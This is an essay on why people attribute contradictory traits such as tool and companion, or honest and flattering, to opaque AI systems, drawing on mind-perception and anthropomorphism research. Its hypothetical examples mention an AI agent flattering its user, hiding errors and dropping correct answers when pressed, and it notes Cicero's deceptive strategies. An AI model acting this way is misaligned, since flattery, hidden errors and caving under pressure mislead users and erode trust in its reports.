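# Why people attribute contradictory traits to AI systems they cannot read, and what follows for trust and oversight

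## What a contradictory attribution is

People attribute minds, motives and characters to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and these attributions are often inconsistent. One person may describe the same system as both a mere tool and a schemer, or as both caring and indifferent. For example, a user asks an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to put a set of accounts in order. When the agent misreads a column, she says it is "just a program". An hour later, the agent praises her filing system, and she tells a colleague that it is "trying to please me".

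Both remarks are attributions, which are a person's judgements that an agent has (or, as in the first remark, lacks) a given trait, motive or mental state. The second remark is also a case of anthropomorphism, the attribution of humanlike mental states or traits to something that is not human. Knowing that the thing is a machine does not prevent this. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), which draws on experiments going back to 1994, people apply norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers even when they know they are dealing with computers. The user may therefore have had the same idea of what the agent is all along. Whether she has contradicted herself is a separate question, and many pairs of remarks that sound contradictory are compatible.

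### Traits as dispositions

Most trait words name dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is a glass that tends to shatter when struck. Striking is the stimulus condition and shattering is the manifestation, and the glass has the disposition even while it sits untouched on a shelf. On the simplest analysis, an object has the disposition to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C came about. Mental states are at least partly dispositional. Mumford's *Dispositions* (1998) describes having a belief as having a disposition to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. Motives are similar. If the agent is trying to please the user, it should praise a bad filing system about as readily as a good one, and she could test that.

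Everyday words for traits often don't specify the conditions they cover. "Fragile" doesn't specify whether breaking when twisted counts or only breaking when struck, and "honest" is at least as vague. Philosophers therefore distinguish conventional dispositions, expressed by a single word, from canonical ones, which specify both the condition and the behaviour. The canonical version of "honest" would have to cover direct questions, unwelcome truths and claims that nobody can check, and an agent might be honest in the first case but not in the other two.

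Observed behaviour is also an imperfect guide to a disposition. A fragile glass in packing material does not break when struck, because the packing protects it. A styrofoam dish would survive the same blow, but it could still end up broken if a bystander who hates styrofoam recognised the sound and tore it apart. A filter that blocks a language model's abusive output works roughly like the packing. The user never sees abuse and may think the model is gentle when the filter is responsible. Philosophers disagree about whether the packed glass keeps its disposition to break when struck, which the packing merely masks, or now has only the disposition to break when struck without packing. Two users could disagree in the same way about the filtered model, even if they agreed about every output they had seen.

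The user with the accounts cannot easily sort this out because she is dealing with an opaque agent, meaning one whose behaviour an observer can see but whose reasons or workings they cannot check. She has only one afternoon's replies, produced under a handful of conditions, and has to guess how the agent would behave under others.

### The two dimensions of mind perception

Mind perception is judging how much something can plan and act (agency) and how much it can feel (experience). This division comes from Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. They showed website visitors 13 characters, including an infant, an adult man, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. In each survey, respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on either one of 18 capacities, such as feeling pain, or one of six personal judgements, such as which character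 they liked more. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

A factor analysis, which looks for capacities that rise and fall together across characters, sorted the 18 into two groups, experience and agency. Experience had eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. Agency had seven, including self-control, memory, planning and thought. Respondents gave God a great deal of agency and little experience. They rated Kismet's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and its experience about the same as a dead person's, according to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025).

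Agency and experience relate to different moral judgments. When Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated strongly with perceived agency, such as the ability to plan (0.82), and weakly with perceived experience, such as the ability to suffer (0.22). The pain respondents expected to feel at harming a character correlated much more with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26).

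The scheme has weaknesses. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variance in the ratings and agency for only 8 per cent, and the respondents were volunteers on a website. Ladak and colleagues note rival models with one, three and five dimensions, though they add that other researchers have reproduced the two-dimensional structure for robots. The scheme is useful here mainly because it separates traits that people tend to confuse. "It plans ahead" and "it feels nothing" belong to different dimensions, so both can be true of the same system. If the user's "just a program" meant only that the agent has no feelings, it does not conflict with "trying to please me", which is a claim about agency.

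### Two senses of projection

An observer who cannot look inside an agent may use herself as a guide instead. This is usually called projection, a term with two meanings. In psychoanalysis, projection is a defence in which a person disowns an unwanted trait and attributes it to somebody else. On this account, a user ashamed of her own tendency to flatter would see flattery in the agent. In social psychology, projection means using one's own beliefs, wishes or traits to estimate those of another agent. This does not require shame or denial, and it applies equally to traits that people like in themselves.

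The defensive kind has some experimental support in people's judgments of each other. *Evidence that projection of a feared trait can serve a defensive function* (2003) reports two experiments. In the first, researchers told participants that they were high or low in repressed anger, then let some of them rate an ambiguous person for anger. Participants told they were high in anger rated that person as especially angry, and after doing so they showed the fewest traces of anger in a word-completion task. The second experiment found the same pattern with dishonesty. Participants in both experiments rated a human being, so neither result bears directly on machines.

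The evidence on AI systems concerns the social-psychological kind. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 people in the United States make nine economic choices, such as how many tokens to wager or to give to a stranger. The same people then predicted, for a bonus, what the language model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, people who chose more themselves also predicted more for the model. Generous participants also predicted more giving in a problem they had never faced, so memory of their own answers does not explain the link. The link was similarly strong when another 300 people predicted other participants' choices. On average, the slope for the model was 0.87 times the slope for humans.

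These are correlations, and they concern preferences about money rather than motives such as a wish to please. There is a causal test for God, another agent people cannot observe. *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (2009) reports that shifting people's own beliefs also shifted their estimates of God's beliefs, but shifted their estimates of other people's beliefs less consistently. Below, "projection" without a qualifier means the social-psychological kind, because only that kind has experimental support where AI is concerned.

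### A test for contradiction

Aristotle held in the *Metaphysics* that one attribute cannot both belong and not belong to one subject at the same time and in the same respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* distinguishes this principle about things from a version about belief, which says that nobody can believe the same thing to be and not to be. The second version seems false as a description of human psychology, since people have plenty of inconsistent beliefs. It is much easier to defend as a norm for rational belief, and in that form it applies to attributions.

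Two attributions contradict each other if the traits cannot both hold and the pair meets four requirements:

- **Same bearer.** Both judgements concern one and the same thing.
- **Same respect.** Both concern the same aspect of it, for instance its truthfulness, and use the word in the same meaning.
- **Same conditions.** Both concern how the thing behaves in the same circumstances.
- **Same person judging.** One person holds both, or moves between them without having learned anything that would justify the change.

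The last requirement rules out disagreement between people. Aristotle distinguished a thing tasting bitter to some people and sweet to others from a thing appearing differently to one person. If one colleague thinks the agent sincere and another thinks it a flatterer, at least one is mistaken, but neither is incoherent. Similarly, a poll in which half the respondents call AI caring and half call it cold shows that the public is divided, but every respondent may be consistent.

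Ambivalence is also not a contradictory attribution. It means having positive and negative evaluations of the same thing, which need not contradict each other. The user may value the agent for its speed and resent it for the praise, just as she may have mixed feelings about a colleague.

A third group of cases involves conditional dispositions. An agent that gives the right answer when asked plainly, but abandons it when the user insists on a wrong one, is honest unless pressed. Someone who calls it honest after seeing the first behavior and spineless after seeing the second may be right both times. Similarly, on Aristotle's distinction between the potential and the actual, a thing can be potentially F and potentially not F, so we can think an agent capable of both deceiving and telling the truth without contradicting ourselves.

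Anyone can reconcile any two judgements by adding a condition after the fact. "Honest except when it lies", for example, is compatible with all possible behaviour. The condition must let us predict which behaviour will appear when. "Honest unless pressed" meets this requirement because a sceptic can press the agent and see what happens.

### Which thing has the trait

The requirement that contradictory traits be attributed to the same thing is harder to apply to AI systems than to people, because "it" can refer to several things in one conversation.

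| Bearer | What it is | A remark that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The trained language model that produces the text | "It knows a lot of tax law" |
| Running copy | One instance of the network at work on one machine | "It has crashed" |
| Persona | The character that the model presents in a conversation | "It is cheerful" |
| Single conversation | One thread, with its record of what has gone before | "It remembers what I said about the invoices" |
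| Company | The firm that trains the model and sells access to it | "It wants me to keep my subscription" |

The network and the persona are the easiest to distinguish. The AI researcher Shanahan points out that the language model is only the core component of a conversational agent, and that it can role-play many characters. A written instruction placed before the conversation can specify the character in any amount of detail. If someone has instructed a persona to be rude, its rudeness is weak evidence of how the network would behave under other instructions.

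Philosophers disagree about which of these things a user is talking to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that it is a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, and not the abstract model or the hardware instance. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) sets out and rejects Jonathan Birch's argument that the persisting companion is an illusion which users project onto the conversation. Birch observes that ten exchanges in one conversation may run on ten copies of a model in ten data centres, with only a text record to connect them. Keeling and Street reply that the character arises in the exchange, as user and model each anticipate what the other will do, and not inside any copy of the model. The exchange can therefore continue while the hardware changes.

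The test works whichever side of this dispute is right, as long as people attribute both traits to the same thing. A user can say "it is kind" about the persona and "it is after my money" about the company without contradiction. Users seldom say which they mean, so a questionnaire that asks about "the AI" may record a contradiction when the respondent was describing two different things.

### The intentional stance

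"Just a program" and "trying to please me" may also describe the agent at different levels. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called it the "intentional stance" when we treat something as having beliefs and goals because doing so predicts what it will do. As Keeling and Street present his view, a system has mental states when attributing them predicts its behavior efficiently, accurately and robustly, and does so better than describing its physical parts or functions. They compare this to the "glider" in the Game of Life, a mathematical game on a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The glider is a pattern of cells that travels across the grid, and although the grid contains only cells, tracking the pattern is a good way to predict what comes next.

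This standard rules out some attributions. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man talks to a volleyball called Wilson, but attributing a mind to the ball does not help predict anything about it. In Keeling and Street's other example, which is closer to a chatbot, two friends play Dungeons and Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a rambling bard. The queen's temper helps predict the next line of dialogue, but a simpler account with only the players' two minds predicts the game more robustly, so the queen and the bard do not count as further minds. Keeling and Street argue that the personas of language models plausibly do count. Their argument assumes, without defending it, that Dennett's view of mental states is correct.

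Under the intentional stance, the user's two remarks can both be true, just as it can be true that there are only cells on the grid and that a glider is crossing it. The agent is a program, and "trying to please me" is a compact prediction of what the program will produce. The remarks conflict only if "just" was meant to rule out even aims in this predictive sense. In that case she has both denied and asserted that the same agent has aims, and the attribution is contradictory unless something in the hour between the remarks gave her reason to change her mind.

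### Uncertainty and contradiction

Uncertainty can look like contradiction from outside. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and express it as a probability. A user who is 60 per cent confident that the agent is candid and 40 per cent confident that it is not has coherent credences, since they add up to 100 per cent. She is dividing her confidence between two opposite traits, not attributing both to the agent.

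But she is inconsistent if she acts on a 90 per cent credence that the agent is candid in one decision and on 30 per cent in the next, with no new evidence in between. Suppose that checking the accounts takes ten minutes, and that an agent which is not candid will have left a hidden error that takes an hour to repair. At 90 per cent, skipping the check loses her 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes on average, so she should skip it. At 30 per cent, it loses her 0.7 × 60 = 42 minutes, so she should check. The break-even point is about 83 per cent, and no single credence justifies both decisions. Now suppose a ticket pays one dollar if the agent is candid. At 90 per cent she would buy it for 90 cents, and at 30 per cent she would sell it for 30, losing 60 cents whether or not the agent is candid.

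Opposite actions alone do not prove opposite credences, because the stakes may differ. If her credence stays at 60 per cent, she should check the accounts, where the expected loss from not checking is 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes. She should not check a shopping list if the check takes three minutes and a hidden error would waste five, since the expected loss is only two minutes. New evidence can also justify a large shift in credence. If she caught the agent hiding an error after the first decision and before the second, a fall from 90 to 30 per cent may be reasonable.

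It is also hard to infer beliefs from behaviour, because people may be able to act as if they believed something without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises this objection to Aristotle, who thought that actions reveal what people believe, whatever they say. He pointed out that people who claim to accept contradictions still avoid walking into wells. Users who say "please" to a program are probably acting as if it had feelings without believing that it does, so their politeness is weak evidence of such a belief. Two decisions by one person about the same system, with the same stakes and no new information in between, are much better evidence of what that person believes.

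## Which conflicting traits people attribute to AI systems

Researchers have found that people describe AI systems as tools and as companions, as competent and as foolish, as neutral and as biased, as obedient and as self-willed, and as mindless and yet morally significant. Most studies can't show whether any one person holds both views in a pair, because they asked each person for a single judgement or published only averages. To find a contradiction, a researcher has to ask the same person about both traits, in the same system and the same respect, and analyse each person's answers separately.

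### Tool and companion

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected the largest set of descriptions in *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they asked 12,933 people in the United States, about 1,000 in each of twelve months, to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They chose metaphors because people often struggle to say directly what they think of a complicated technology. They excluded some answers, including 276 that closely resembled ChatGPT's own, which left 11,790 metaphors. They used software to sort most of these into 50 groups by similarity of meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors".

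Tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives made up 10 per cent of the answers, about the same as brains. Search engines came next with 9 per cent, then assistants with 8. Only 2 per cent of people compared AI to a friend. Over the period, however, comparisons to friends, teachers and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became rarer. The share of metaphors that treated AI as humanlike rose by 34 per cent. Cheng and colleagues measured this with a language model that estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as humanlike.

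Each participant gave one metaphor, so the contrast between "tool" and "friend" is a disagreement between people. The trend compares different people in different months, so it doesn't show anyone changing their mind either. Participants may also have been thinking of different things, because the question was about "AI". A person who wrote "calculator" may have been thinking of a chatbot, while a person who wrote "Terminator" was thinking of a film. Even if one person had given both answers about one chatbot, they wouldn't conflict, because "tool" describes what it is for and "friend" describes how it behaves towards its user. A guide dog, for example, is both a working aid and a companion.

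Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, came closer to observing a conflict within one person. They ran three workshops with 22 qualitative researchers, who interpret interviews and similar material. Participants filled in a survey about AI, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity to summarise invented interview transcripts, then chose a picture to represent AI and discussed the experience in a group. An analyst compared what each participant had said about AI with what they had typed to it.

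Participants often described AI in one way and dealt with it in another, a mismatch Gulay and colleagues call "relational dissonance". One participant described AI as a car they were driving and as "just a glorified chatbot", but had typed "Excellent work!" to Claude. Another compared writing prompts to learning to ride a bike, a technical skill, but had asked Perplexity, "What if I took a constructivist approach?", much as one might ask a colleague.

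This design meets the requirement that one person does the judging, and more or less meets the requirement that the traits are attributed to one thing. It does not meet the requirement that they are attributed in the same respect, because calling something a tool is a judgement and praising it is an action. Praise, like saying "please" to a program, is weak evidence of a belief, and may be meant to steer the next reply. Gulay and colleagues accept this, and say the term implies neither a felt conflict nor an error. They also acknowledge that the workshops may have produced some of the behaviour, because the recruitment poster advertised "relational dynamics" and the instructions told participants to work "in partnership with your AI". Even so, the seven participants who mainly gave the system orders did not exchange compliments with it.

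### Competent and foolish

Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor for warmth and competence by comparing its wording with lists of words that people associate with each quality. All 20 dominant metaphors scored as competent on average, including "thief", the only one that scored as cold. Over the period, warmth scores rose by 41 per cent and competence scores fell by 8 per cent. The scores are crude, however. For example, the software scored "a robot that can learn over time" as warm.

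Some people described AI as both competent and foolish in a single answer. One compared it to an uncle who has a lot to say and is right half the time. Another described a personal assistant who gets tasks right "most of the time". Neither answer is contradictory, because each describes one level of reliability, and anything that is right half the time will look clever on some occasions and foolish on others. A third person described a genius friend without much emotional capacity, praising AI's intelligence while criticizing its emotional limits.

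People also disagree about which tasks an AI system can do. For *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) showed more than 450 people from over 30 countries eight pairs of invented AI products in late 2023. One pair was an app that looks for skin conditions in photographs and an app that listens for signs of dementia in speech. Participants said which product in each pair they would trust more and could explain why, and Inie analysed the 3,099 explanations they wrote. One respondent doubted that a photograph could reveal a skin condition, while another thought pictures were more accurate than recorded conversation. One thought language was easy for a machine because people agree on what words mean, while another thought it was hard because of accents and dialects.

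These are again different people. They were also guessing, because the products did not exist. A single person who trusted the skin app and distrusted the dementia app would be consistent, since the tasks are different.

Workshop participants were similarly split over whether AI only repeats what it has absorbed. One of Gulay and colleagues' participants said that AI systems are "like parrots", while another, in a different workshop, credited them with a creative leap. Gulay and colleagues treat the contrast as part of a collective dissonance. That may fairly describe a profession whose members have not yet agreed, but it is not evidence that either participant was inconsistent.

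### Neutral and biased

Inie sorted the explanations into four lines of reasoning, which she calls rationales:

| Rationale | Basic belief | What raises trust |
|---|---|---|
| Human favouritism | A system cannot perform as well as a person | A person controls the system or checks what it produces |
| Black box | We should not trust what we cannot question and explain | Experts can evaluate the output, and the description says how the system works |
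| OPSEC (from "operations security") | We should be cautious about any use of AI | Little personal data is involved and a failure would do little harm |
| Wicked world, tame computers | Many real problems are too messy for an algorithm | The task looks simple, or consists of numbers |

In these explanations, respondents treated opacity as a reason to trust a product less. They preferred one product because its description contained more information about how it worked, and another because more was disclosed about its data. One man preferred a legal research tool for lawyers to a similar tool for jurors because lawyers could check the answers, while jurors would not know how to question them. He was less concerned about the tool's opacity than about jurors being unable to tell when it was wrong.

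But respondents did not always notice gaps in their knowledge. In some versions of the descriptions, Inie had replaced "neural networks" with "weighted networks", a less familiar name for the same technology. One respondent concluded that the product did not use neural networks and was therefore likely to be more accurate. So a description that hides the technology can raise trust, even among people who would object to the technology if they recognised it. The analysis covers people's stated reasons but not which products they chose, so it cannot show how much opacity affected their decisions.

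The contrast between neutral and biased AI appears only faintly in this material. One man thought that a jury could use "as much objective help as it can get", while a woman objected that machine learning "has the potential for bias" and refused to be educated by a machine. The two were apparently discussing different products. Respondents rarely used the vocabulary of fairness, with "fair" and words beginning with "ethic" each appearing three times in more than 3,000 answers. Inie cautions that people may have such concerns without using those words.

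If one person called the same system neutral and biased, the two descriptions would contradict each other only if "neutral" meant "free of systematic error". It can also mean having no stake in the result. A badly adjusted kitchen scale is neutral in that sense, but it still errs in the same direction every time. A legal tool could likewise have no stake in who wins a case and still reproduce a prejudice from past judgments.

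Inie notes that one person could use all four rationales and weigh them differently for different systems. This would not be inconsistent, because someone can trust a computer with sums and distrust it with sentencing. Some respondents expressed mixed feelings in a single answer. One woman disliked a product's collection of personal data but expected that data to make the product more accurate. She was ambivalent about one feature, and both of her judgements may be correct.

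### Obedient and self-willed

The evidence for this pair consists mostly of individual remarks. In Cheng and colleagues' collection, 4 per cent of answers compared AI to a genie or a similar magical figure, and 2 per cent to an animal. Some people in the animal group described training a dog with rewards, which suggests obedience. One compared AI to a tame wolf, which they called "really cool" but potentially dangerous. Another wrote that a dog can be gentle and loving but might suddenly bite. Similarly, a participant in Gulay and colleagues' workshops knew roughly how to approach a cat, but thought of cats as wild animals inside and therefore unpredictable.

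Each of these people mentioned both sides when speaking about one thing. The answer about the dog describes gentle behaviour so far and uncertainty about the future, which is a coherent belief about an opaque agent. In the answer about the wolf, "tame" describes how it behaves now and "dangerous" describes what it could do in other circumstances. The answer doesn't specify those circumstances, so nobody could use it to predict an attack.

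Several participants opened their chats by telling the system that it was an experienced or excellent qualitative researcher, then gave it detailed orders. Gulay and colleagues see a deeper tension here and consider this combination of expertise and subordination untenable. Their chat records do show people moving from giving orders to exchanging ideas within minutes, sometimes after the system had praised them. But the combination is familiar from ordinary employment. A hospital manager can direct a surgeon's timetable without doubting the surgeon's skill, and a user can think that a system knows a great deal and still expect it to do as it is told.

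### Mindless and morally significant

Ladak and colleagues asked the same people about both sides of this pair. They showed each of 975 US adults a random 13 entities from a set of 26, 14 of them AI systems, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each. Participants rated each entity's agency, experience, moral agency (whether its own acts can be right or wrong) and moral patiency (whether what others do to it can be right or wrong). Each scale ran from 0 to 100 and combined two questions. For moral patiency, participants judged how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved.

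| Scale | Lowest-rated entity | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4.0 | Jennie (robot puppy), 21.9 | Cicero (plays the negotiation game Diplomacy), 39.4 | 93.7 |
| Experience | Plate, 3.6 | Roomba (robot vacuum cleaner), 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9.3 | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car, 54.6 | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 11.7 | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | 95.4 |

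ChatGPT's ratings varied by trait. They did not differ significantly from a rock's for experience or from a cat's for moral agency. Participants thought it deserved more moral concern than a rock but less than an ant. Some of the differences between systems may come from how they were described. Cicero's description mentioned that it can use deceptive strategies, and Cicero received the highest rating for agency.

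This study meets more of the requirements than the others, since the same person answered all eight questions about a named system on the same page. The requirement that the traits conflict in the same respect is harder to meet, because "it feels nothing" concerns experience and "it can do wrong" concerns moral agency. People can separate the two, as their views of corporations show. Participants rated a corporation's moral agency well above that of every AI system, yet few people think that a corporation feels pain. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) extend the point to moral standing in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, writing that attributing competence to a system doesn't imply that it has welfare or a claim to moral treatment.

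"It feels nothing" and "it would be wrong to harm it" are closer to a contradiction, but both can be true if the harm is wrong for some other reason, for example because the robot puppy belongs to somebody who loves it. They conflict only for a person who thinks that the system can be wronged for its own sake and that only things with feelings can be wronged in that way. Participants were not asked for their reasons, so the ratings don't show who holds both of these views.

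Average ratings can also suggest a view that nobody in the group holds. Suppose that 80 out of 100 people rate a chatbot 0 for experience and 0 for moral patiency, while the other 20 rate it 25 and 100. The averages are 5 and 20, which look like the view of somebody who thinks the chatbot is almost mindless but deserves some moral concern. Ladak and colleagues found that participants who attributed more experience to an AI system tended to attribute more moral patiency to it, which suggests that many people connect the two. Their data contain each person's ratings, so an analyst could count how many people rated a system at zero for experience but high for moral patiency.

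Surveys give very different impressions of how many people consider AI systems mindless. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* summarises a survey, apparently Colombatto and Fleming's from 2024, in which most participants in the United States attributed at least some form of phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, to language models. People who were more familiar with AI attributed more. Ladak and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey by Anthis and colleagues in which only 10 per cent believed ChatGPT is sentient, and 20 per cent believed at least some existing AI system is.

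The gap between "most" and 10 per cent could exist without anyone having changed their mind, because the surveys questioned different people and asked about different things. Anthis and colleagues defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, which is narrower than having some form of experience. Someone who suspects that ChatGPT is slightly aware could therefore belong to the majority in the first survey and answer "no" in the second.

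People's opinions can also change on very little evidence. Ladak and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its replies to three short prompts. The change was not a contradiction, because they had learned something between the two ratings. Other people might have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same replies. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which a single cue in a dialogue made some respondents more inclined to see consciousness and others less. Averaging such responses could suggest that a cue has no effect when it has strong effects in both directions.

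### How firm these attributions are

If a short message can change what people attribute to an AI system, some of their disagreement may depend on what they last heard about it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether videos of less than five minutes could change these attributions. They randomly assigned 470 adults in the United States, none of them AI specialists, to watch one of three videos or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and explained what they are good for. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three had the same introduction, conclusion, narrator and explanation of how models learn from data.

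Afterwards participants rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had seen the companion video averaged 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. The difference appeared in cognitive capacities such as remembering things (5.00 against 4.47) and in those the researchers call emotional, which also include intentions and free will (2.15 against 1.62), but not in bodily capacities such as feeling tired. The effect remained without the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard. The machine and tool videos did not reliably change the ratings.

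Nine months later, in August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video had a similar effect. Overall, the new participants rated cognitive capacities lower than the earlier ones had (5.22 against 5.58) and emotional capacities about the same.

In this second study, participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants were randomly assigned to use Theta either before or after rating the capacities. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who had already used Theta gave cognitive capacities an average rating of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not yet used it. There was a similar gap after the tool video, but no reliable one across all the videos together. A system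 that keeps contradicting itself gives people reason to lower their ratings, so the lower ratings are what one would expect if people revise their attributions when they get evidence.

The results suggest that how much mind people attribute to language models can change, but only within limits. Five minutes of video raised the average rating by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and even the companion group placed emotional capacities near the bottom. Confidence is a poor guide to how firm people's views are, because participants who watched any of the videos, whatever its message, were more confident in their ratings than those who watched none.

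Seeing more of a mind in the system was not associated with trusting it more. In the first study, people who had seen the tool video reported more trust in the output of language models than people who had seen the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). In the second, the videos did not change how often people gave the same answer as Theta overall, but people who had seen the machine video agreed with 57 per cent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62 per cent for all participants.

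None of this is contradictory attribution by the four-part test, because each participant saw at most one video and rated the capacities once. The videos were assigned at random, so the experiment does support the claim that some people who rated language models low after the machine video would have rated them higher after the companion video. An ordinary survey could not support that claim about individuals. But those people never gave the higher rating. To find contradictory attributions in the same person, researchers would have to show the same people opposing messages at different times and ask about the same capacities after each. People regularly hear such opposing messages outside the laboratory, and Chen and colleagues say it is unclear which would prevail.

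## How people fill in a mind they cannot observe

People form a view of an AI system even when nobody has told them what to think. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that three factors determine how readily people see humanlike traits in something that isn't human. The first is how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to fit. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. The third is the wish for company, which matters mainly for the relationships people form with such systems.

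### From a cue to a guess

People begin to infer a mind when they get a cue that something is an agent, and the cue can be slight. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel studied how people see moving geometric shapes on film. Heider later wrote that such a film is chaotic to a viewer who sees only movement, but becomes orderly once the viewer gives the shapes motives (quoted in Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010, *Making Sense by Making Sentient*). With a chatbot, the cue is usually a reply in ordinary language.

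The cue doesn't show what the agent wants or believes, so observers draw on what they know best, themselves and other people. Young children do this freely with animals because they have a concept of themselves before they know much about other creatures. They do it less as they learn about animals from experience or from the people around them. According to Waytz and colleagues, people are also more likely to project their beliefs and desires onto things that look or move like humans, just as they project more onto people who seem similar to themselves.

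Motives then influence how long the observer keeps this human default. If she wants to predict what the agent will do next, the human model appeals to her because it gives her a prediction at once. But Waytz and colleagues add that the same wish to understand can lead her to another concept if it fits the agent better.

This condition helps explain the remarks of the user from the first section, who called her agent "just a program" when it misread a column and said it was "trying to please me" when it praised her filing system. She already knows that programs misread columns, so she can explain the mistake without a motive. She has no equally familiar mechanical explanation for the praise, and a human one comes easily to mind. The theory can therefore accommodate both remarks, but this is also a weakness, because the theory can predict which one she will make only if we already know which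 concept will come to her mind.

### Unpredictable machines

People often treat a faulty computer as though it were being difficult. In a survey cited by Waytz and colleagues, 79 per cent of people said they scolded their computer when it didn't do what they wanted, and 73 per cent said they cursed it. Swearing at a computer, like being polite to one, is weak evidence that a person believes it has a mind, so Waytz and colleagues asked about minds directly in six studies.

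The first was a survey in which 49 students marked on a line how often their computer gave them trouble and how much it seemed to have a mind of its own. The two answers had a correlation of 0.52. Another 63 students marked how much their computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires, which had a correlation of 0.34 with trouble. The survey can't show that the trouble caused the impression. Students who know little about computers, for example, might have more trouble with them and also be more inclined to see minds in them.

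In the next four studies, the researchers changed either how predictable a device seemed or how much participants had to gain from predicting it. The table gives the average ratings for mind, intentions, emotions and similar traits, on scales that start at 1.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of gadgets | 32 | Unpredictable or predictable | 2.02 or 1.69, out of 7 |
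| Gadgets, with brain imaging | 23 | Unpredictable or predictable | 2.73 or 1.58, out of 5 |
| Robot that answers questions | 55 | Half yes and half no, mostly yes, or mostly no | 1.87, 1.57 or 1.26, out of 5 |
| Robot on video | 63 | Paid to predict it, or only watching | 2.20 or 1.65, out of 7 |

The gadget study used 30 robotic devices, each with two descriptions, one that made it seem predictable and one that made it seem unpredictable. One device was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner programs Clocky either to run away or to jump on her when she presses snooze. In the unpredictable version, it does one or the other and she can't choose. Participants saw half the gadgets in each version and were told to answer literally.

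Participants attributed more mind to the unpredictable gadgets but found them less attractive and less efficient, so seeing a mind in a machine is different from liking it. However, participants also expected to have much less control over the unpredictable gadgets (2.85 versus 5.11 for the predictable ones), so the study can't separate the effect of unpredictability from the effect of lacking control.

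It is unlikely that the explanation is simply that the word "unpredictable" reminds people of humans. Waytz and colleagues asked 39 other people which kind of movement is more typical of a human, and 24 chose predictable movement. When asked which kind of behaviour in a device would remind them more of a human, 15 chose predictable, 17 chose unpredictable and seven chose neither.

The brain-imaging study tested whether people who say that a gadget has "a mind of its own" mean it only as a figure of speech. Participants rated gadgets while in a scanner, and the unpredictable ones produced more activity in a region at the front of the brain that is also active when people think about other people's minds. Waytz and colleagues conclude that the phrase may be more than a metaphor. They acknowledge that the region also responds to rewards and failed predictions, but they found that its activity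 rose and fell with that of a wider network that other researchers have linked to thinking about minds. This is still indirect evidence of what the participants were thinking, and four of the 23 gave every gadget the lowest rating.

In the question-answering study, visitors to a museum in Chicago typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. A computer answered at random, using one of the three proportions of yes and no in the table. Visitors found the robot with an even mix the least predictable and attributed the most mind to it. They attributed significantly more mind to it than to the robot that mostly said no, but the difference from the robot that mostly said yes was not significant, so the evidence that predictability matters is weaker than the overall result suggests. Because the answers were random in every version, the visitors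 must have supplied any mind they saw.

In the video study, participants watched six clips of a robot, each cut off before the action ended. One clip left open whether the robot would put the dishes in the drawers or on the counter, and another whether it would hit back at a person who had struck it. Half the participants had to predict the outcomes and were paid a dollar for each correct answer. They attributed more mind to the robot than the others did, but we can't tell whether the prediction task or the payment made the difference. The paid group also tended to rate the robot more highly on unrelated traits such as efficiency, and the effect on mind was not reliably larger than the effect on those traits.

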